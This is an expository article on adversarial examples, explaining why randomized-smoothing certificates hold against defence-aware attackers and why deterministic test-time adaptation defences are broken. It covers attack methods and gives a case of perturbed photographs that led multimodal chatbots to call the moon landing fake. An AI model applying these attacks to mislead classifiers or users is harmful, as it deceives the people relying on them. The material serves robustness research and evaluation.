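# Why randomized smoothing is sound against adaptive adversaries and deterministic test-time adaptation is not

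## Attackers, defences and what a guarantee must cover

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the problem to spam filters in 2004 and to earlier theoretical work. Research on it grew into a large field after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to construct such inputs for neural networks.

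Randomized smoothing defends a classifier by adding random noise to many copies of the input, classifying each copy and returning the most common label. Test-time adaptation defences modify each input, or adapt the model to it, before classifying it. A smoothed classifier has a mathematical guarantee that small alterations to the input cannot change its answer. Most adaptive defences have no guarantee, and researchers have broken many of them. Explaining this difference requires specifying exactly what an attacker may do and which system a guarantee covers.

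### Small changes to an image

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the field its standard example by adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and a human viewer cannot tell the two pictures apart.

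The pattern came from the network itself. Let J be the cost that training tries to make small, so that J is high when the network is wrong. The gradient of J with respect to the image shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the cost grow. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here δ is the perturbation, the change that the attacker makes to the input x.

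Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model only adds up n weighted inputs, and its weights have average size m. If the attacker shifts every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has a great many. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out in the sum, so random noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

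Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of the Apollo 11 moon landing until several public image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) placed it close to the phrase "fake news". ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, whose weights they had never seen, then told the user that the photograph was fake. They altered seven more photographs of well-documented events in the same way and queried six commercial and open models five times about each photograph. The share of answers that called the event fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview. The attack used only techniques that had been publicly known for years.

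### What the attacker may do and know

No classifier can withstand an attacker who can replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. A defence therefore needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

For images, researchers usually limit the attacker's capabilities with a norm, a measure of the size of δ. The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every value by up to the limit, while an L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can spread over many pixels or concentrate in a few.

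The L2 and L∞ limits can differ greatly. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a perturbation of L2 size 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). The moon-landing attack had an L∞ limit of 8/255, which allows every pixel value to change by 8 levels at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so such a perturbation can reach an L2 size of about 12. In general, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞, so a guarantee for every perturbation up to L2 size R also holds up to L∞ size R/√d, which is small for large images. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) uses this conversion.

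Norm limits are a crude model of real attacks. Someone disguising malware does not care how many bytes change so long as the program still works. Carlini and colleagues call these limits "highly limited" but defend them because a system that fails against small, well-defined perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Precise limits are also needed because nobody can prove or refute a claim of robustness to "reasonable" changes.

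Since the nineteenth century, security engineers have followed Kerckhoffs' principle, assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and relying only on a small secret that is easy to replace. For a classifier, this means the attacker has the architecture, the trained weights and a full description of the defence. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each query can stay secret, because the attacker cannot extract them in advance. A random vector that the defender picks once and adds to every output does not qualify, because an attacker could recover it by comparing the outputs with those of an undefended copy.

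Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) set the same limit on the attacker's knowledge in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Their attacker has the parameters of the classifier and any helper networks and knows what the defence computes at test time, but does not have the state of the random number generator. This restricts the attacker less than it may seem to, because they still know the distribution of the noise and can run their own copy of the system many times to choose a perturbation that works on average.

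A defence also does not make a model more robust merely by making attacks more laborious. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that robustness has not increased if the search for an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" turns up throughout this literature with three different meanings, two of them about attackers and one about defences.

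A defence-aware attacker designs the perturbation against one particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls this an adaptive attack. If the defence cleans up the image before classifying it, the attacker looks for a perturbation that still works after the cleaning.

A multi-round attacker acts several times and chooses each perturbation after seeing what happened before. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study one who tampers with what a game-playing program sees. The perturbation at each step may depend on all earlier states, actions and observations, and only the total is limited:

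√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + …) ≤ B

In the video game Pong, such an attacker can save most of the budget B for when the ball nears the paddle.

An attacker can be adaptive in both senses. The term is also ambiguous in research on attacks against language models. *PIPETTE* (2026), on malicious instructions hidden in text that AI agents read, replaces "adaptive" with "defense-adaptive" and "iterative-adaptive", and *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) lists defence-aware attacks and attacks staged over several turns as separate gaps in its own tests. Below, "adaptive attacker" means a defence-aware one unless stated otherwise.

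The third meaning of "adaptive" concerns the defender. Croce and colleagues call a defence static if its procedure and parameters stay fixed after training, and adaptive if it changes the input or the parameters in response to the inputs it receives. Some adaptive defences "purify" the image, for instance by running an optimization meant to remove the perturbation. Others adjust the network's weights or internal activations. We call all of these methods test-time adaptation to distinguish this meaning from the other two.

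Adaptive defences are attractive because they can respond to the image in front of them, whereas a static model must handle every possible input with one set of parameters. Test-time adaptation has also shown promising results against natural disturbances such as common image corruptions. Users of randomized smoothing have another reason to adapt. Lyu and colleagues consider smoothing inflexible and say it either lowers accuracy or certifies only against small attacks. But the nine adaptive defences that Croce's group examined took between 2 and 518 times as long per image as the static models underneath them.

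### The system that the guarantee describes

All of these defences fit one formula. Write f(x; θ) for a classifier with settings θ, applied to the input x. The settings may be network weights, a correction to add to the image, or the amount of noise. Write θ(x) for the settings that the system chooses when it receives x. The system that users meet, the deployed predictor, is then

F(x) = f(x; θ(x))

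The procedure that turns x into θ(x) is called the adaptation rule, and it is part of F. In a static defence, θ(x) is the same for every x. Basic randomized smoothing is static. Its only setting at test time is the noise level σ, which Cohen and colleagues specify does not change with the input. The noise draws vary, but F(x) is the label with the highest probability over all possible draws, which is a fixed function of x.

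A certificate is a proved statement that the label stays the same for every perturbation up to a given size R, the certified radius. It is sound if the statement is true of the deployed predictor:

F(x + δ) = F(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R

In full, the left-hand side is f(x + δ; θ(x + δ)). The system receives only the perturbed image, x + δ, so it computes everything from that image, including its settings θ.

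Because the definition covers every δ, it applies regardless of how the attacker found δ, how much computing power that took or what the attacker knew. A certificate guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct, so a classifier that labels every image "gibbon" has an unlimited certified radius. A sound method may also fail to certify an input that is in fact safe. Cohen's group call such methods conservative, or "sound but incomplete", and randomized smoothing is one of them.

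In practice, the statement has to be about F itself, not a simplified version of F. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how a proof can fail to cover the deployed system even without test-time adaptation. Verifiers prove facts about a network as an ideal mathematical function, but a deployed network runs on computer arithmetic, which rounds. With one common number format and rounding mode, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász et al. built networks that use such differences to detect the environment they are running in and change their behaviour there. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, because its proof covered the ideal network and the deployed one behaved differently. Rounding is a side issue for the defences discussed here, but an adaptation rule is a far larger part of a system than its rounding errors, and a guarantee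 must cover it too.

### Proofs and measurements

Most defences have no certificate. Researchers instead attack a set of test images and report robust accuracy, the share that the classifier still labels correctly under the attacks they tried. A stronger attack could lower this figure, so it is only an upper bound on the true value. When a defence does provide certificates, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy at that radius, so no future attack within that radius can reduce accuracy below it.

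Random testing does little to close the gap. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker would search for that case. Testing with attacks is better, but it has often missed weaknesses. In 2017 almost no published defences were tested against attacks designed specifically to break them, and by 2020 nearly all were. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined from leading conferences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

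There is still a case for measuring robustness empirically, because proofs tend to cover only small perturbations. The 2019 guide to evaluation noted that the best unproven defences often appeared orders of magnitude more robust than any defence with a proof. This comparison can overstate the gap, because attacks give an upper bound on the robustness of an unproven defence, while a proof gives a lower bound. A low certified figure may reflect a cautious proof as much as a fragile classifier.

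Randomized smoothing has a guarantee that holds against adaptive attackers, and deterministic test-time adaptation does not. Secrecy does not explain the difference, because the attacker may know every detail of either defence except future random draws. Both defences also compute their answer from the input that the attacker has tampered with. Randomness alone is not enough, since three of the nine adaptive defences in the study by Croce and colleagues were randomized, and all nine turned out to be less robust than their inventors had reported. Nor does a defence need to respond to an attack to have a guarantee. The smoothed classifier applies the same noise level to every input and is proven robust to every perturbation within its radius.

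## Why a fixed smoothed classifier withstands every attack within its radius

Randomized smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier, which may be a neural network of any size or design. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give a noisy copy of the input:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The last expression means that each pixel value gets its own independent Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

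Cohen and colleagues proved that these probabilities determine a certified radius. Suppose that f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least pA, and gives them any other label with probability at most pB. Then g returns A for every perturbation whose L2 size is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. An earlier proof by Lécuyer and colleagues, based on differential privacy, gave a smaller radius for the same classifier.

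### Deriving the radius

An image x is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Adding noise to x produces a cloud of points centred on x, and adding noise to the perturbed image produces a cloud of the same shape centred on x + δ. The points that f labels A form a region of this space, and pA is the share of the first cloud that lies in that region. The attacker can move only the cloud, because the region depends only on f. The proof bounds the share of the cloud that a shift of length ‖δ‖ can move out of the region.

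For a large neural network, nobody can map the region. The proof therefore considers every region that holds a share pA of the first cloud and looks for the one that holds the least of the second. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, gives the answer. It compares the densities of the two clouds at each point z:

(density of the cloud around x + δ) / (density of the cloud around x) = exp(δᵀz/σ² + constant)

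The worst region consists of the points where this ratio is lowest. Let S contain every point where the ratio is at most t. Any other region with the same share of the first cloud leaves out part of S and includes an equal share of the first cloud from outside S. The part left out has at most t units of the second cloud for each unit of the first, while the part added has more than t. The swap therefore cannot reduce the share of the second cloud, so no such region is worse than S.

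The ratio depends on z only through δᵀz, which measures how far z lies in the direction of δ. S is therefore a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For S to hold exactly pA of the first cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves S with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

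Label A has at least this probability at x + δ, whatever f looks like. The same argument in reverse shows that a rival label, starting from at most pB, can rise no higher than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Class A remains more probable than every other class as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius R.

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A perturbation of size 0.3 shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by 0.6 standard deviations, so A still has a probability of at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6) = Φ(0.68), or 75%. At size 0.64 the guaranteed probability falls to 50%, so the certificate doesn't cover larger perturbations.

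In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 length of about 194, some 300 times the radius in this example. But the noise is spread over 150,528 directions, and only its component along δ matters for the proof. That component has a standard deviation of 0.5 however many pixels the image has, so the number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

Cohen et al. also proved that no larger radius can be certified without knowing more about f. For any perturbation longer than R, the half-spaces from the proof give a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed label changes. For a two-class linear classifier, whose regions are half-spaces, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

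### Why knowing the defence does not help

The proof applies to any perturbation δ and uses only its length. An attacker who has the weights of f, σ and the proof can work out which direction does the most damage, but the bound already allows for a base classifier that is as weak in that direction as pA and pB permit.

Attacks succeed much more often outside the certified radius R. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) reports that Cohen's group attacked a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found adversarial examples for 17% of images at 1.5R and 53% at 2R. The paper also describes an attack by Cullen and colleagues that uses the certificate to narrow its search. The attack skips all perturbations inside the certified radius and therefore succeeds more often than earlier attacks.

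The argument needs the same f and the same σ at x and at x + δ. The base classifier can be random, and it can clean up or transform each noisy copy, as long as it applies one fixed rule to every copy. If the defender changed f after seeing the input, the regions would move when the attacker moved the cloud, and the comparison would fail. If σ varied with the input, the two clouds would have different widths, and the worst region would no longer be a half-space.

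### Estimating the smoothed classifier

The smoothed classifier g is a deterministic function of x, but nobody can calculate its probabilities exactly for a neural network. The system therefore has to estimate them from a random sample.

The certification procedure from Cohen's group has two stages. The system first classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as its candidate, A. It then classifies 100,000 new copies and counts the votes for A, because reusing the votes that selected A would tend to overstate its lead. A standard statistical formula converts this count into a lower bound on pA that is too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001. Setting pB to 1 − pA simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the lower bound is not above one half, the system abstains.

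If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to A, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.63. The radius would be 0.64 if the probability were known to be 0.9. Very large radii are harder to certify because, even when all n votes agree, the best available lower bound is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ even for a classifier that gives every image the same label. At the same α, certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

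The noise level must also be low enough for the base classifier to recognise objects through the noise. Cohen's group trained their base classifiers on noisy images. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it certified a radius of 3 for 12% of the images, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

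Cohen's group took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Predicting a label without a radius needs far fewer noisy copies of the image, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The prediction procedure returns the leading label only if its lead is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit this rule without violating the certificate. Just inside the radius, A's probability may be only slightly above one half, and a perturbation that lowers it that far will make the system abstain most of the time. To prevent this, a defender can certify a smaller radius within which A's probability stays well above one half. In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, it stays at or above 60% for perturbations up to size 0.51.

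In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing against attackers who can only query the classifier. The settings that gave high certified robustness were very different from those that stopped these attacks while preserving accuracy.

### Fresh noise and repeated queries

Randomness can make a deployed system easier to fool. If a system uses new noise each time and answers a certain input correctly with probability p, the probability that it answers correctly on all of N attempts is p^N. When p is 0.99, a hundred attempts produce at least one error 63% of the time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They compared ordinary smoothing with a version that reused the same noise for every prediction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs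 in ten classes, ordinary smoothing was less robust against repeated attempts, even when each prediction used 100 noisy copies of the input.

Lucas and colleagues also ran a gradient-based attack on both versions. With about five or more noisy copies per prediction, the two were equally robust. They concluded that the robustness they measured comes from combining many votes near the input, not from the unpredictability of the noise.

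A system that uses fixed noise loses its certificate if the attacker knows the noise. In the extreme case, the system uses a single noise vector ε₁ and returns f(x + ε₁), so the attacker can subtract ε₁ and attack the undefended base classifier. More vectors make the attack harder, but the system still takes a majority vote over particular points, while the theorem is about probabilities over all possible noise. The failure rate α holds for any input chosen before the system draws the noise. An attacker who sees the noise first can look for an input on which that particular sample is misleading.

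Drawing new noise after the input arrives restores the guarantee for each query, and lowering α limits the chance of error across repeated queries. With α at one in a million, the chance of any wrong label in a thousand queries is at most 0.1%. Lowering α this far reduces the maximum radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ with 100,000 votes.

The votes must also be independent. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the example of a base classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 for every call after that. The certification vote would be unanimous for label 0 and yield a large radius, but the classifier would later return 1 even for inputs within that radius. A network that updates its own weights between queries can also violate the independence assumption.

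### Predictable and biased random numbers

Computers usually generate the noise with a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program that computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who has the seed can compute the whole sequence. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) found seeds based on a fixed string or the system time in widely used machine-learning frameworks. An attacker who guesses such a seed can predict the supposedly fresh noise before choosing a perturbation.

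Cryptographers solved this problem long ago. They draw secret seeds from a range too large to search, reseed often, and use generators whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true randomness. Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that scans a software library for random functions and replaces the insecure ones at runtime. It slows the program moderately, or considerably if it also tests the quality of the random numbers during the run.

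Noise can also have the wrong distribution. Dahiya and colleagues consider an attacker who has tampered with the random number generator, which is a stronger attacker than one who only knows how the defence works. They modified the default generator in NumPy, a popular numerical computing library. This generator produces 64-bit numbers, and one bit in each sets the sign of the resulting Gaussian noise. In the most aggressive version of the attack, they set this bit so that the noise was never negative.

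The noisy copies then all lie on one side of the input, so the votes contain no information about the other side. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the claimed radius grew by more than half for 28% of the images whose predicted label stayed the same, and in one case it was 81 times too large. At their default settings, the randomness tests that NIST recommends did not detect the attacks. Dahiya's group wants NIST to update the tests, which it designed for cryptography and which examine bit streams rather than the Gaussian values that smoothing uses.

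### Rounding errors

Even noise that no one has tampered with does not follow the Gaussian distribution exactly, because computer arithmetic rounds. Voráček and Hein used this rounding to build a counterexample in which the input is a single number. Their base classifier subtracts 210/255 from the input, adds it back, and outputs 1 if the result exactly equals the input.

In exact arithmetic the answer would always be 1. On a computer, adding noise to 210/255 gives a number that almost always passes the test, because the addition has already removed the digits that the test would round away. Noise added to 0 keeps those digits and passes only 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the smoothed classifier therefore assigns label 1 to the input 210/255 with a certified radius of 1.26, but assigns label 0 to the input 0, which is 0.82 away and so within that radius.

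The proof relies on the overlap between two Gaussian distributions. In computer arithmetic, however, adding noise to one centre can produce many values that adding noise to the other cannot, so a base classifier can detect which centre the noise came from. Detection gets easier with more pixels. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein describe a second image that differs by at most two brightness levels per pixel value, yet a noisy copy of the first has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. They used this to build a two-class classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 test images, although every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could use the same method to obtain false certificates on a known test set.

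The repair makes rounding part of the base classifier. The system rounds each noisy pixel value to the nearest whole brightness level before passing it to f. This leaves a limited number of possible outcomes, so the program can calculate the probability of each with exact arithmetic. It then draws the rounded values directly from these probabilities, using only random whole numbers, and never adds inexact noise to the image. In the counterexample, the certified radius drops to 0.6, which is safely below 0.82.

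The repair adds almost no computing time if the system draws one set of noise and reuses it for a whole batch of test images. The repaired method then takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 for the usual method. Reusing the noise is valid as long as nobody chose the images after seeing it. With new noise for every image, the time rises to 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 8.7 to 129 seconds on ImageNet. For the ordinary networks that Voráček and Hein tested, the old and new methods certified nearly the same share of images at every radius. So far, the flaw has produced large errors only in classifiers built to exploit it.

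Rounding can also distort the computed radius. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside computed radii, including those of linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact radius. On images of handwritten digits, one classifier had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925, and a perturbation of computed size 333.6087764918924 changed its label. The attack worked about half the time on random linear classifiers, but about 5% of the time when they also allowed for rounding in the size of the perturbation.

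Jin and colleagues' result for randomized smoothing is less convincing. They report success rates of up to 21%, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack and suggest that sampling error explains the reported successes. The attack evaluated up to 1,000 candidate perturbations per image by simple majority vote, so some would appear to change the label by chance. Jin and colleagues' own figures support this explanation. At σ = 3, for example, the success rate fell from 8.8% with 100 votes to 0.4% with 10,000, and more votes reduce sampling error without making the arithmetic more precise. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability α.

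The rounding error depends on the data and the model, so subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably correct for it. Jin's group constructed linear classifiers that remained vulnerable even with the radius reduced by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper limits guaranteed to enclose the true value. When they reported the lower limit of the radius, their attack's success rate against random linear classifiers fell to zero.

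### Discarded votes

Some smoothing methods discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and count only the votes from the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) showed that using the winner's share of the retained votes as pA in the usual formula can produce a false certificate.

The system retains a noisy copy and labels it A with probability s_A, and it retains a copy, whatever its label, with probability ζ. The winner A therefore has a share s_A/ζ of the retained votes. The points that the system retains and labels A form a fixed region, so the Neyman–Pearson argument limits how fast s_A can change with the input. But the share also depends on ζ, which changes with the input too.

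Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten noisy copies, and the classifier assigns 90% of the rest to class A and 10% to its only rival. A then receives 9% of all the noisy copies and the rival receives 1%. The usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ with 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.49σ with the true values of 0.09 and 0.01.

The counterexample needs only a single number as input. The noise level σ is 1, and the base classifier's confidence in label 1 at the noisy value u is 9^u/(1 + 9^u). The filter keeps a noisy value only if the confidence in either label exceeds 0.9. This leaves the values below −1, which get label 0, and the values above 1, which get label 1. By symmetry, the smoothed label changes at 0.

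At the input −0.1, the chance of a noisy value below −1 is Φ(−0.9) = 0.184, and the chance of one above 1 is Φ(−1.1) = 0.136. Label 0 therefore gets 57.6% of the retained votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.191. But the label changes at a distance of 0.1, and the input 0.01 gets label 1. Every component of this defence is fixed and the noise is Gaussian, but the guarantee fails because the proof doesn't account for the probability of retention, which depends on the input.

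Adjusting the winner's share cannot fix this, however cautious the adjustment. Khilji and colleagues proved that for any share between one half and one, some filter produces that share even though the label changes arbitrarily close to the input.

The same error appeared in released software. AuditVotes, by Lai and colleagues, includes a confidence filter for smoothed image classifiers and computes its radii from the votes the filter keeps. Khilji's group tested the published AuditVotes model for CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25 and a confidence threshold of 0.9, on 128 images selected without looking at the model's output. For twelve images, they found a perturbation inside the claimed radius that changed the label, and they confirmed each change with new samples. The perturbations were between 86% and 99% of a lower bound on the claimed radius. The result does not show how common such failures are,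 because the group searched a small, selected set of images.

The repair leaves the predictor unchanged and counts the discarded copies. If the system draws N copies, it divides each label's retained votes by N instead of by the number it retained. These fractions estimate the probabilities of fixed regions, so the usual formula applies again:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B))

s_B is the corresponding probability for the most likely other class. In practice the system uses a lower confidence bound for s_A and an upper one for s_B, which requires no extra runs of the model. In the one-dimensional example, the repaired formula gives (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the label change.

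The filter's apparent benefit disappears when the discarded votes are included. The table shows the share of test images classified correctly with a radius above 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set of the same kind as CIFAR-10's.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, radius from retained votes only (unsound) | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Filter, discarded votes counted | 32.0% | 17.5% |
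| No filter | 39.2% | 24.0% |

The original formula remains valid for filters whose retained points form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The retained noise then satisfies the same bound as ordinary Gaussian noise. The set in the counterexample has a gap between −1 and 1, so it is not convex. For some sets with gaps, a proved limit on the spread of the retained noise gives another valid certificate, which can be larger than the one from counting discarded votes. Khilji's group designed such a filter and tested it on 2,000 images at radius 0.2. The new certificate covered 892 correctly labelled images, compared with 725 for counting discarded votes and 948 for smoothing without any filter.

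## Why adapting to the input does not outwit an attacker who knows the rule

Advocates of test-time adaptation see the rigidity of defences such as randomized smoothing as a weakness. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) wrote that any fixed model, even one that uses randomness, is a "sitting duck" because an attacker who finds a mistake can exploit it repeatedly. Goodfellow called for models that keep changing during use, but had no complete design for such a model.

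A certificate partly addresses this worry, since no perturbation within the certified radius changes a smoothed classifier's prediction. But certified radii are small, and most classifiers have no certificate. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces a defence that adapts to each batch of images it receives, and argues that this gives the defender an advantage that no static model has.

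### The last-move argument

Wang's group argue that the defence has the last move "and therefore an advantage". An attacker has to submit a perturbed image before the system responds, and the system can then clean the image or retune the model. They call the gradient that guided the attack "stale" because it belongs to the model's old settings.

The weak premise is the one about the stale gradient. A defence-aware attacker knows the adaptation rule. If the rule is deterministic, the attacker can run it on any candidate image x + δ and obtain the exact settings θ(x + δ) that the system will choose. The attacker then searches for the perturbation that does the most damage to the complete system:

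maximize J(f(x + δ; θ(x + δ)), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and J is again the loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. This search can take much more computation than attacking f with fixed settings, but it is the same kind of problem because the deployed predictor F is one fixed function of the image.

The defender picks the adaptation rule before deployment. The attacker, who knows the rule, then picks δ, and the system responds as the attacker has already calculated. The system sees only x + δ, while the attacker also knows the original image and its correct label.

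A system with a single number x as its input shows how an attacker can exploit the adaptation rule. The system returns label 1 if x is above a threshold θ(x) = 3 − 3x, and label 0 otherwise. At x = 1, the threshold is 0. If it stayed there, the label would survive any change smaller than 1. But lowering the input to 0.7 raises the threshold to 0.9, so the label changes. The whole system returns label 1 exactly when x > 3 − 3x, or equivalently when x > 0.75. It is therefore an ordinary classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.75, and its true radius at x = 1 is 0.25.

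Wang's group confirm that their update is deterministic, given the input, the model and any earlier updates, and their system restores its original settings after each batch. It therefore does not meet Goodfellow's demand either. The same batch always gets the same answers, so an attacker who has found a mistake can repeat it. (A system that carries its changes over to later inputs faces a multi-round attacker, which is a separate problem.)

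### Cleaning the image and retuning the model

The anti-adversary defence, by Alfarra and colleagues, is a simple purifier that changes the image without changing the network. The system first classifies the image to get a provisional label. It then alters the image with two gradient steps that raise the classifier's confidence in that label, and classifies the result. The idea is that an attack lowers confidence in the correct label, so raising the confidence should cancel the attack.

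However, the defence reinforces the provisional label, which is already wrong if the attack has succeeded and already correct if it has failed. As Croce and colleagues point out, making a classifier more confident in its own prediction does not change the prediction. Apart from rare numerical errors, F gives every image the same label as f, so every adversarial example for f is also one for F.

The defence from Wang's group, called dent, mainly adapts the model. A classifier gives each class c a probability p_c, and the entropy of these probabilities is

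H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Entropy is low when the classifier is confident. For each batch of images, dent adjusts the network's normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through it. It re-estimates the mean and variance of these signals, then changes each layer's scale and shift to lower the entropy. In the main experiments, it repeated this 30 times before classifying the images. A variant with separate scales and shifts for each image used only six steps. Dent can also blur the images, adjusting the amount of blur to lower the entropy.

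Wang's group added dent to networks that had undergone adversarial training, the standard way to make a static model more robust by training it on perturbed images. They then tested these networks with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations up to L∞ size 8/255, dent raised one network's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 74.7%, and the per-image variant raised it to 82.3%.

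AutoAttack was built for static models, so Wang's group also designed two attacks against dent. One computed perturbations on the unadapted network and then submitted them to dent. The other mixed perturbed and ordinary images in the same batch. Neither attack calculated how a perturbation changes the update, which an attacker needs to know to steer the update.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) examined a group of defences that includes dent. It describes an attack on them as two nested optimization problems, in which the attacker searches for a perturbation and the defence optimizes its model in response to each candidate. Even weak versions of this attack broke earlier defences of this kind that had withstood AutoAttack.

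### Why early tests gave high scores

Most strong attacks climb the gradient of the cost in many small steps, and return to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. Against an adaptive defence, they need the gradient of F, which includes the effect of the adaptation. Suppose a purifier starts from the received image z₀ and repeatedly lowers some objective L, with step size η:

z_{t+1} = z_t − η∇L(z_t)

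Each step from z_t to z_{t+1} multiplies a small change in z_t by I − η∇²L(z_t), where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient of F contains the product of these factors over all the steps. If the attacker's software treats ∇L as a constant, the ∇²L term disappears and every factor becomes I. The attack then proceeds as though the purifier passed every change in the image to the classifier unaltered.

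PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, drops the second term by default. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) kept this term when they retested CLIPure, a purifier that optimizes an image's representation. The robust accuracy of CLIPure's two versions fell from the reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0% for both.

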